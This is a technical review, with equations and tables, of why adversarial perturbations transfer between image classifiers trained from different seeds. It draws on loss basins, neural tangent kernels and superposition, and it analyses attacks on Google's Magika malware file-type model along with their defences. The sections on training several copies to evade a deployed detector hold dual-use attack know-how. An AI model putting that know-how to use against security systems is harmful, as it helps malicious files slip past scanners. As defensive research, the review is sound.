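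If networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations because they learn the same brittle features, architectures that learn more from the relabelled images should also be easier to fool with perturbations made for another network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that had been perturbed against a ResNet-50 towards fixed target classes and relabelled to match. Architectures that scored higher on normal photographs after this training also tended to be fooled more often by perturbations from the ResNet-50 when they were trained ordinarily. This supports their account, but the study compared only five architectures, and it did not compare networks that differ only in their seeds.

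In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these images were considerably resistant to attack. Both experiments are good evidence that part of the weakness comes from the data, so every copy could learn it. Neither experiment measures how much of a typical perturbation is due to the data.

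### Non-robust solutions from any starting point

Gradient descent can also lead every copy to a fragile solution even when an equally accurate robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on $d$-dimensional inputs that have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

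Their simplest example has $d$ training inputs, each along a different coordinate axis, half of them positive and half negative. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per input and give every training input a score of $\pm 1$ with the correct sign:

- **Robust network:** unit $j$ has weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. Each input activates only its own unit and is $\sqrt{d}/2$ away from activating any other.
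- **Fragile network:** unit $j$ has weights $x_j/d$ and no bias. Each input activates its own unit and lies exactly on the threshold of all the others.

In the fragile network, a small step towards all the negative inputs at once activates all $d/2$ units for those inputs. Each unit contributes $-4/d$, so together they contribute $-2$, which changes a score of $+1$ to $-1$. The step has length $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ in any dimension, whereas the robust network's safe distance is about 28 for $d = 3{,}072$.

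Gradient descent favours solutions like the fragile one because they have smaller weights. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, very long training with infinitesimal steps makes its weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. At such a point, the weights of unit $j$ are

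$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_{ij}\, y_i x_i , \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0 ,$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's output weight. The initial weights have disappeared from this formula, because they are negligible compared with the weights that training has added.

A unit that counts in favour of the positive class thus has weights that point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and the reverse holds for a unit that counts against it. Vardi and colleagues use this to construct a single perturbation direction,

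$$z \propto \sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

which raises the inputs of all the units for the positive class and lowers those of all the units against it. Subtracting $z$ flips every positive training example, and adding it flips every negative one. With $m$ training examples and balanced classes, the length of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. The direction depends only on the training data, so it works on every copy that training can reach.

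The theorem requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, a condition that CIFAR-10 fails with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. An extension covers larger datasets if the examples on the margin, meaning those with the smallest scores, satisfy the same conditions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ still flipped the predictions for all points on the margin, which made up at least 92% of the data. The perturbation's length was almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units.

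The experiments used a $z$ computed from each trained network's own margin points, so they did not directly test transfer between seeds. But two sets that each contain 92% of the same points must share at least 84% of those points. If the points are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the directions computed from the two sets would be at least about 0.9.

This result is consistent with the one about leftover weights because the two describe different stages of training. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Ordinary training stops much earlier, when initial weights can still matter. Their theorem also guarantees only that $z$ fools every copy, not that it is the most damaging direction for any of them, so copies could share $z$ and still have quite different gradients.

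### What very wide networks predict

If training is short, making the network wider removes some of its dependence on initialisation, but not all of it. In a very wide network with a small learning rate, training is "lazy", in the sense of the previous section. What the network learns then depends on the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x') ,$$

which measures how much a training step on image $x'$ changes the output at image $x$. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training and is the same for every random initialisation. If $X$ stands for the training images and $Y$ for their labels, long training with a squared loss gives an average output of

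$$\bar f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y .$$

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the gradient of this function to compute adversarial perturbations. Since the function contains no trained weights, an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can compute the perturbations before the target is trained. Tsilivis and Kempe found that these perturbations also fool wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates on tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

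However, $\bar f$ is an average over initialisations, and a single network deviates from it. Training fits the gap between the labels and the network's initial output $f_0$, so the final output is

$$f(x) = \bar f(x) + \Big[f_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X)\Big] .$$

The bracket is zero on every training image but generally not elsewhere, and its gradient differs for every seed. For a linear classifier, the kernel is $x \cdot x'$, and the bracket reduces to the output of the leftover weights. Greater width therefore makes all copies learn the same way, but they still keep part of the random function they started with. Starting from a network whose output is zero for every image would remove this part too.

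Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's prediction into features, one for each eigenvector of $K(X,X)$. Features with large eigenvalues are learned first and tend to be robust, while many of the later ones are predictive but brittle, like those Ilyas and colleagues describe. The features were surprisingly consistent across architectures, which may help explain why perturbations transfer to networks with other architectures as well as to retrained copies.

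In networks of ordinary size with ordinary learning rates, however, the kernel changes substantially during training, so two copies can also come to differ in how they learn.

### Interference between features

Two copies can learn the same features and still arrange them differently inside the network. The arrangement matters if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one partly activates others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), this happens because a network can suppress the small interference from normal inputs, but an attacker can choose an input for which many small overlaps add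 up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested what this means for transfer between seeds. Their networks received separate evidence for each of $k$ classes and had to name the class with the most evidence. A linear layer $W_e$ compressed the input into fewer than $k$ dimensions, and a second layer read out each class $c$ along a vector $w_c$. The most effective $L_2$ perturbation for raising the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

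$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s) .$$

A perturbation along this direction also changes the evidence for other classes, in proportion to their overlap with it. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula. When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed.

The formula also determines which differences between seeds matter. If a second copy has the same arrangement of vectors but rotated by a matrix $Q$, its best perturbation is

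$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s) ,$$

exactly the same as before. Every weight can differ between two copies without any effect on their adversarial directions, as long as the angles between their features are the same.

Whether the angles are the same depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on evidence that was independent between classes, correlated in pairs of classes, or correlated around a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to be active together. They compared 45 pairs of seeds in each condition.

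| Correlations in the input | Similarity of arrangement between seeds, six classes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Without correlations in the data, no class is more likely to be next to one class than another. Seven classes evenly spaced around a circle can be in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and all of them work equally well. The seed determines which one the network learns. This source of seed-specific weakness differs from leftover weights because training does change the weights involved, but without favouring any one arrangement. Correlations in the data remove this dependence on the seed.

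In image classifiers, the arrangement of classes is much more consistent. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. Across five seeds, the overlaps between class vectors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.89 on three other datasets. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together.

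These correlations describe only the last layer, and the layers before it could still respond to pixels differently in each copy. The overlaps also explain less about attacks when the last layer is wider. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps and the effect of a perturbation on the other classes fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. An ordinary ResNet18 has 512 dimensions there, although strong weight decay can reduce the number it effectively uses.

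The consistency also disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues took a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between initialisations. They suggest that the usual arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses, so nothing favours one order when a network confuses almost none. Very accurate copies may therefore share less in their last layer, though copies that start from the same pretrained weights could still share much in their earlier layers.

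## How much the loss landscape explains

Researchers often explain the differences between networks trained from different initial weights by describing the training loss as a landscape. A network's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss is the height at that point. Training moves the weights downhill into one of many basins. Two solutions lie in the same basin if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. In this explanation, different initial weights lead to different basins, networks in different basins compute different functions, and different functions have different adversarial weaknesses.

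An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, so the relevant surface is the loss as a function of the input. This surface has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image, while the weight space of a ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million. The loss in weight space is averaged over the training images, but the loss in input space is computed for one image and its perturbed versions, most of which were not used in training. We therefore cannot infer how far apart two networks' adversarial directions are from the fact that the networks lie in different basins in weight space.

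### Predictions from different seeds

The best-known evidence that different initial weights lead to different functions comes from *Deep Ensembles*, by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from several initialisations and saved the weights at many points in each run. Networks saved during the same run made similar predictions. The final networks from two different runs made different predictions much more often, and their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular.

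Fort and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They compared the output probabilities of five networks at a time using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if all five give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart.

| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence |
|---|---|
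| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps in weight space from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Random weights resembling the last steps of one run, varied along five main directions | 0.087 |
| The same, with each weight varied separately | 0.034 |

Independent runs differed about 2.5 times as much as points along one run. They also differed most on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

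But independent runs still have a lot in common. Fort and colleagues derived how often two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. For two networks with accuracy $a$ and $C$ classes, the share is

$$2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1} .$$

If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made errors independently, and their errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would disagree on 18.9% of images. Summers and Dinneen's networks, which had that accuracy, disagreed on only 10.7%, so they must have made many of the same errors.

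Networks also fall into separate basins only when they are compared along straight lines. The loss rises steeply on the straight line between two independently trained networks, but Fort and colleagues, like others before them, found curved paths along which it stays low. The predictions still change along these paths, so two networks can have the same loss and be connected by a low-loss path, yet compute different functions.

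None of these measurements used adversarial images, and disagreement on labels is a poor guide to differences in adversarial directions. If two networks' scores differ by a constant, they will disagree on images near the decision boundary even though their input gradients are identical everywhere. Conversely, two networks with different leftover weights can agree on every image in the data subspace while their off-data gradients are unrelated.

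### How much variety one basin contains

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks have to lie in different basins to differ from each other. They studied ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Averaging raises accuracy only if the members make different errors, so the gain in accuracy indirectly measures how much the members differ.

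They built ensembles of five ResNet20 networks in several ways. For an ordinary ensemble, they trained each network separately. To keep all five in one basin, they trained a single network partway, copied it, and continued training each copy with a different data order. Earlier work had shown that such branches end up in the same basin if they separate late enough. In a third version, they also trained each branch to imitate the outputs of a network from another basin, a technique called distillation.

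Averaging the five members' weights in random proportions tests whether the members share a basin. The averaged network's accuracy was 71.7 percentage points below the members' own when they were separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.1 points below when they were branches of one network.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

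| Ensemble | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| Branches in one basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| Branches in one basin, with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |
| Separate runs, with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |

Without distillation, the branches kept 51% of the gain from separate runs. The share was 54% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, and 72% on CIFAR-10. A single basin therefore contains a good deal of variety, but less than separate runs produce.

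Lion and colleagues conclude that distillation largely recovers the knowledge of several basins inside one. This is true of the ensemble's accuracy, but the improvement came from better members, whose average accuracy rose by 1.8 points while the gain from averaging fell slightly. To rule out that distillation simply improves training, they also applied it to separate runs and found that the ensemble hardly improved. But those members also became more accurate, and the gain from averaging shrank. When both ensembles are distilled, averaging within the single basin provides 69% of the gain that averaging separate runs does on CIFAR-100.

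Lion and colleagues found that earlier branching made the networks more varied but less likely to share a basin. On CIFAR-100, all five networks shared a basin only if they separated after about 40 passes through the data. As Summers and Dinneen's results would suggest, networks that separated at the very start behaved like an ordinary ensemble, even though they had the same initial weights and differed only in data order.

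Measuring how well adversarial perturbations transfer between branched copies could also separate two explanations of adversarial weaknesses. Copies that branch from the same initial weights have the same leftover weights. If leftover weights cause most seed-specific weaknesses, perturbations should transfer unusually well between these copies, even if the copies end up in different basins. If the basin matters more, transfer should be no better than between ordinary copies unless the branches separate late enough to end up in the same basin. Lion and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of predictions, but not transfer.

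### Separate basins with the same weaknesses

Two networks can lie in separate basins and have exactly the same blind spots. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. If a network multiplies its input by $W_1$, applies the same function $\sigma$ to every hidden unit, and multiplies the result by $W_2$, then for any reordering $P$ of the units

$$W_2 P^{\top}\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) .$$

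Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output or input gradient for any $x$, so every perturbation that fools one version also fools the other. A layer with 100 units can be arranged in about $10^{158}$ ways, most of which put the network far from its original position in weight space.

A network with two hidden units is enough to produce a barrier between two such versions. Let

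$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x| ,$$

and let the label depend on whether $|x|$ is greater than 1. The weights of the hidden units are 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives −1 and 1, which computes the same function. A fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the straight line between the two versions, the network computes $|1-2\lambda|\,|x|$. At the midpoint this is zero for every input, so all inputs get the same label. The two versions are identical classifiers with a region of high loss between them.

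Retrained copies are not exact reorderings of each other, since they disagree on some images. But Lion and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that two wide enough copies would share a basin if the units of one were reordered to match the other's. Earlier work had found such reorderings for pairs of networks. Lion and colleagues tried to bring all five members of an ensemble into one basin in the same way, with only partial success. Reordering reduced the averaged network's loss of accuracy from 71.7 points to 14.6 on CIFAR-10, but only from 68.2 points to 41.0 on CIFAR-100.

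Even where reordering succeeds, it cannot affect transfer. Suppose that copy B lies outside copy A's basin and that a reordering moves it inside. The perturbations computed on A that fool B are the same before and after the reordering, so sharing a basin cannot in itself be what makes perturbations transfer. For the same reason, the nearly perpendicular weight vectors that Fort and colleagues found do not show that two networks have different weaknesses. A network and a random reordering of it would usually be far apart too, even though they have the same weaknesses.

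### One basin with different weaknesses

Networks in the same basin can also have almost unrelated adversarial directions. None of the papers on basins makes this argument, but it follows from the results on leftover weights. Take the two linear classifiers from that discussion, which share the trained part $s$ and have different leftover parts $r_A$ and $r_B$. On the straight line between them, the weights are

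$$w(\lambda) = s + (1-\lambda)\,r_A + \lambda\,r_B .$$

The leftover parts don't affect the score of any training input, so the training loss is the same for every $\lambda$. The classifiers therefore share a basin, even though $r_A$ and $r_B$ are almost perpendicular. The usual loss functions are convex for a linear classifier, so there is only one basin and every copy lies in it.

The argument also works for the two-layer ReLU networks of Melamed and colleagues. Gradually replacing the off-data part of each hidden unit's weights in a trained network with a new random vector does not change any unit's response to a training image. The loss therefore stays constant, but the network ends up with a completely different off-data gradient. Weight decay favours solutions with smaller off-data weights, but it does not create a loss barrier between them.

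Lying in separate loss basins is neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to have different adversarial weaknesses. Separate basins and different weaknesses may still tend to occur together, since runs that diverge early in training can end up in different basins and also respond differently to small perturbations.

### Attacks from many networks near one solution

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) found in *LGV* that an attacker gains a lot from attacking several networks close to a single solution. The gain would be small if copies in one basin shared most of their weaknesses. The sources were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different initial weights, and the main target was a publicly distributed ResNet-50. The target's training recipe may have differed from that of the sources, so it can't strictly be counted as a retrained copy. They ran a 50-step attack with an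 $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images that the target classified correctly.

| Source of the perturbations | Share of images that fooled the target |
|---|---|
| One trained network | 45.3% |
| The same network, with random noise added to its weights at each attack step | 60.6% |
| One network with the average of 40 sets of weights | 84.9% |
| All 40 sets of weights, one per attack step | 95.4% |

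The 40 sets of weights came from training the original network for another ten passes through the data at a high, constant learning rate and saving the weights four times per pass. The rate was chosen to be high enough for training to leave the original basin, so the 95.4% figure is not evidence about what a single basin contains.

The result with random noise is better evidence, because the noisy networks were as accurate as the original and probably still in its basin. Gubri and colleagues also tried adding noise directly to the input gradient, which did not help. For a small weight change $e$, the input gradient becomes approximately

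$$\nabla_x L(w_0 + e) \approx \nabla_x L(w_0) + J e ,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the gradient responds to each weight. Weight noise therefore changes the gradient most along directions to which the network's weights are sensitive, while noise added to the gradient changes every pixel independently. In this approximation the average of $Je$ is zero, so averaging alone would just give back the original gradient. The improvement must come from effects that the approximation leaves out, such as curvature, or from the attack's use of signs.

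This is hard to explain if seed-specific weaknesses come only from leftover weights. Networks near one solution share the same leftover weights, apart from the added noise, so averaging over them would not remove the seed-specific component. But these networks probably had hardly any leftover weights. Gubri and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 30 passes, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier ones, which multiplies the effect of weight decay by about ten. Over roughly 150,000 steps, this would shrink an unused weight by a factor of $e^{15}$, to less than a millionth of its initial size. The differences between these networks must therefore come mostly from weights that training did change.

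Gubri and colleagues explain the gain by suggesting that the input landscapes of source and target have similar shapes but are slightly shifted. If the source's loss has a narrow peak at a perturbed image, the target's loss may be low there, whereas a broad peak is more likely to overlap with the target's. They plotted the average loss of both networks around 500 images, and the contours looked like shifted versions of each other.

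The 40 networks also lie in a flatter part of weight space than the original network. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in the steepest direction. It was 558 for the original network, 168 for a typical one of the 40, and 30 for the network with averaged weights. Flatness is only part of the explanation, because attacking any one of the 40 was not enough, even though each lay in a flatter region than the original.

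The variation among the 40 sets of weights is also useful around other solutions. Gubri and colleagues repeated the procedure from an independently trained network, took each new set's deviation from the new sets' average, and added these deviations to the average of the first 40 sets. Across the $L_\infty$ attacks on eight target architectures, the success rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than with random noise, but 7.5 points lower than with the first network's own deviations. The benefit is surprising because the hidden units in the two networks are in unrelated orders. It may come from something that does not depend on the order, such as how much the weights vary in each layer.

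Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, used source networks from several regions of weight space. They raised the learning rate at regular intervals to move the network to a new region, then lowered it and saved several sets of weights there. On ImageNet, perturbations from these networks transferred as well as those from an ensemble of 4.3 to 4.9 independently trained networks, depending on the attack. The reported figures imply that this took only about 1.7 times as much computation as training one network.

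The result shows that new initial weights are not essential. Cyclical training of this kind combines variety within regions and between them, so the result does not show how much each contributes. Fort and colleagues tested the same kind of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that networks from different cycles of one run made more similar predictions than independently trained networks. An attacker can apparently compensate for this similarity by collecting several networks in each cycle.

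### Predicting transfer from the input landscape

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for predictors of transfer in input space. They started from the linear approximation of the target's loss. If $g_T$ is the target's input gradient and $\varphi$ is its angle to the source's gradient, an $L_2$ step of length $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by about

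$$\Delta L_T \approx \epsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos\varphi .$$

The length of $g_T$ measures how easily any attack can harm the target.

Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer better between classifiers with better aligned gradients, using classifiers that distinguish the digits 8 and 9. These included linear models, decision forests and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, each with stronger and weaker regularisation. The source and target had separate training sets of 5,900 digits. Pairs with better aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and attacks crafted on the source came closer to doing as much damage to the target as a white-box attack would. Both relationships were statistically significant, and the same pattern appeared in the DREBIN malware data.

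Strongly regularised models were harder to fool but better sources on average. For the neural networks, regularisation meant weight decay. Shrinking leftover weights should have both effects, as we saw for linear classifiers. Networks trained on MNIST have such weights to shrink, because many pixels at the edges of the digits hardly vary. But weight decay also makes a network's function smoother, which could have the same effects. The experiment did not compare networks that differ only in their seeds.

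Demontis and colleagues also proposed measuring how much a source's loss varies when its training set changes:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L\big]^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over training sets from the same distribution. Types of model whose loss varied more were worse sources. One could define the same quantity for seeds by averaging over initialisations, but it would be a poor measure of how much retrained copies differ. Demontis and colleagues compute the variance at the unperturbed image. If every copy classifies that image correctly with high confidence, all the losses are close to zero and so is the variance, even if the copies' gradients are perpendicular. The cosine measures the difference directly.

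### Flat solutions and robustness

Flatness in weight space might also make a network robust to changes in its input, since some changes to an input are equivalent to changes in the weights. If the first layer multiplies an image $x$ by $W$, then

$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x .$$

Adding $\delta$ to the image has the same effect on the network as changing $W$ by the second term in the bracket. If the loss is flat in weight space, small changes of either kind would seem to do little harm.

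However, this weight change depends on the particular image, while flatness usually describes the average loss over many images. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, at individual images. For the final layer, their measure is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) ,$$

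where $w$ is the layer's weights, $\phi(x)$ is its input, and $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. They proved that a small $\kappa$ limits how fast the loss can rise around the image, as long as the earlier layers do not amplify small changes too much.

But $\kappa$ depends heavily on the network's confidence, whether or not its answer is correct. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 on the decision boundary, where both probabilities are one half, and about 0.02 when one of them is 0.99. When Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness during an iterated attack on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it peaked where the predicted label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial images ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

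In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final layer's weights by factors of up to 50, which made the network more confident and the loss around most images flatter. The same perturbed images still fool the network, however flat the loss becomes, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest. An attack that follows the gradient may fail to find these images because the gradient is close to zero. This may have happened in Haldar and colleagues' long training runs.

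Flatness also does not measure the direction of the input gradient, so two copies can have the same $\kappa$ at an image but perpendicular gradients there. Walter and colleagues' main experiments did not compare seeds, but their results do suggest a reason why the broad peaks that Gubri and colleagues describe help attacks transfer. An image deep inside a flat region where the source network is confidently wrong is well past that network's decision boundary, and such images are the most likely to fool another copy.

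## What an attacker gains by training copies

When a model's weights are secret but its architecture, data and training recipe are public, an attacker can train copies of the model and attack those instead. In their work on Bayesian neural networks, Gubri and colleagues define an attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the strength of weight decay, but doesn't know the weights and gets no feedback from the target.

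To this attacker, the target's weights $\theta$ are a random draw from all the weights that training could have produced. The best perturbation is the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label $y$, averaged over those draws:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\,p(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta)\,\big] .$$

An attacker can approximate this average by training several copies and attacking them all at once. The additive model used earlier to split perturbations gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. The table uses the shared fraction estimated earlier, $\rho = 0.135$, and the linear approximation for perturbation length.

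| Copies attacked together | Cosine with an unseen copy's direction | Length needed, relative to a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 2.7 |

An attacker who trains copies can learn only the shared direction, not the component specific to the target's seed, however many copies they train. In this model, a well-resourced attacker who doesn't know the target's weights needs a perturbation 2.7 times as long as a white-box attacker would. Keeping the weights secret protects a network only if the attacker cannot use a perturbation that long.

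Copies of an image classifier also take little compute to train. Gubri and colleagues needed 11.6 exaflops of training to reach a 94% success rate on ImageNet with independent networks, and 2.4 with the cyclical training described earlier. An exaflop here is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, so a processor that performs $10^{14}$ per second would train the independent networks in about 32 hours.

### A malware-detection system with a new seed

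*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a new seed protects a model in commercial use. The model is Magika, a neural network from Google that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail uses Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner not designed to detect it.

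Google had published the Magika weights that Gmail was using, so Nasr and colleagues could start with a white-box attack. They used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes per file made Magika misclassify 90% of them.

The simplest defence was to retrain the model with a new seed and keep the new weights private. When Nasr and colleagues computed the attack on one retrained model and tried it on another, it succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. They compare this with 90% for the white-box attack, but that attack needed only five bytes, so the gap at ten bytes is probably wider.

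A new seed therefore gives considerable protection against an attacker with a single copy. But as Nasr and colleagues added copies, the success rate rose towards that of a direct attack on the target, and they needed to change fewer bytes to reach a success rate of 50% or 90%. They conclude that even attackers without much computing power can get past this defence by changing more of the file or making several attempts.

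The averaging formula predicts the rise, but it also predicts a remaining gap at small budgets. Magika's copies may share more than 13.5% of their adversarial directions, or the byte budgets may have been large enough to make the gap unimportant. The formula is only a loose guide here because it assumes small steps along a gradient, and replacing a byte is a large jump.

The models were also not strictly retrained copies, because they differed in data order as well as initial weights, and the attacker trained on a separate collection of 20 million files with a similar distribution. An attacker with the target's own training data would probably do at least as well.

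### Secret seeds and secret keys

Nasr and colleagues then tried to make the private model differ from the attacker's copies in other ways. Changing the architecture made attacks from a single copy less successful than changing only the seed did. Changing which parts of a file the model reads also weakened attacks from a single copy. But with up to 4,096 copies that read different parts, the attacker's success rate rose above 90%.

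They also tried training the public model so that its input gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, because attacks transfer between models whose gradients align. This defense worked against an attacker who had only the public model, but it failed against one who applied the same training method to several more models.

Adversarial training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had seen in training still succeeded almost every time.

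The defence that worked best scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds, to each block of 16 bytes. An attacker who trained 512 models with different keys and seeds had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

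The averaging formula may explain why a secret key protects the model better than a secret seed. Copies with different seeds learn from the same bytes in the same form, so their gradients share a direction that averaging can recover. With different keys, the same change to a file reaches each network in a different form. If this reduces $\rho$ to nearly zero, the limit $\sqrt{\rho}$ is also nearly zero, and training more copies gains the attacker very little. This explanation is an inference, since Nasr and colleagues did not measure gradient angles between models with different keys.

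Nasr and colleagues aim only to ensure that the file-type model is no longer the weakest part of the system, and do not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples. Gmail put the keyed model into production, and they report that their earlier attacks no longer work on it. But the tests and the defence both come from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, and an attacker who can query the deployed model does better than one who relies on transfer. Using more rounds of AES also reduced accuracy considerably, so the method may not suit tasks where the patterns are subtler than the differences between file types.

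### One attempt or many

Katzir and Elovici consider transfer too unpredictable to be a practical threat, but their claim is about whether one particular perturbation will fool one particular target. Many attackers need only one success and can keep trying, which may explain why the Magika results seem to conflict with their view.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

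$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

At the 35% rate for a single copy of Magika, five attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Even at the 8% that Katzir and Elovici measured on MNIST, 28 attempts would give a 90% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, which matters most when the attacker has to use one particular image. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, transfer depended heavily on the image, so repeated attempts on a resistant image would mostly fail. An attacker who can switch to another image or file is better off, because the average success rate then matters more than the result for any one input.

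Unpredictability therefore gives some protection against an attacker with one source model, one input and one attempt. It gives much less protection if the attacker can try many inputs, and attacking several copies together also makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

Repeated attempts are even more effective when the attacker can use feedback from the target. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used source networks to guide an attack that queries the target and gradually shrinks the perturbation. With one ResNet18 as the source, the perturbation's median $L_2$ length fell from 19.45 after 1,000 queries to 1.66 after 10,000. With five ResNet18 sources, it fell from 11.27 to 0.98. In this experiment, extra queries helped more than extra sources. The sources were trained on a limited set of images from outside the target's distribution, so they were probably less useful than true copies.

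### How many sources help

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked up to 64 image classifiers at once, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a chosen wrong label. They found that the success rate on unseen classifiers followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C ,$$

where $T$ is the number of sources and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the setting. Every doubling of $T$ therefore adds the same number of percentage points. This can't continue indefinitely, since the rate cannot exceed 100%.

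The averaging formula gives a similar pattern at first. With $\rho = 0.135$, each of the first three doublings raises the cosine by between 0.04 and 0.05, but going from 32 to 64 copies adds only 0.015. The gains level off later when $\rho$ is smaller. Liu and colleagues used sources with many different architectures, which probably share less than retrained copies do, so their results do not show that 64 copies of one network would keep helping in the same way.

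Results on true copies are less clear. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 networks, differing only in their seeds, on CIFAR-10. They attacked one, three, five or seven copies at a time, looking for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. The success rate on unseen copies was similar to or slightly lower than the rate on the attacked copies, and did not seem to depend on how many copies they attacked.

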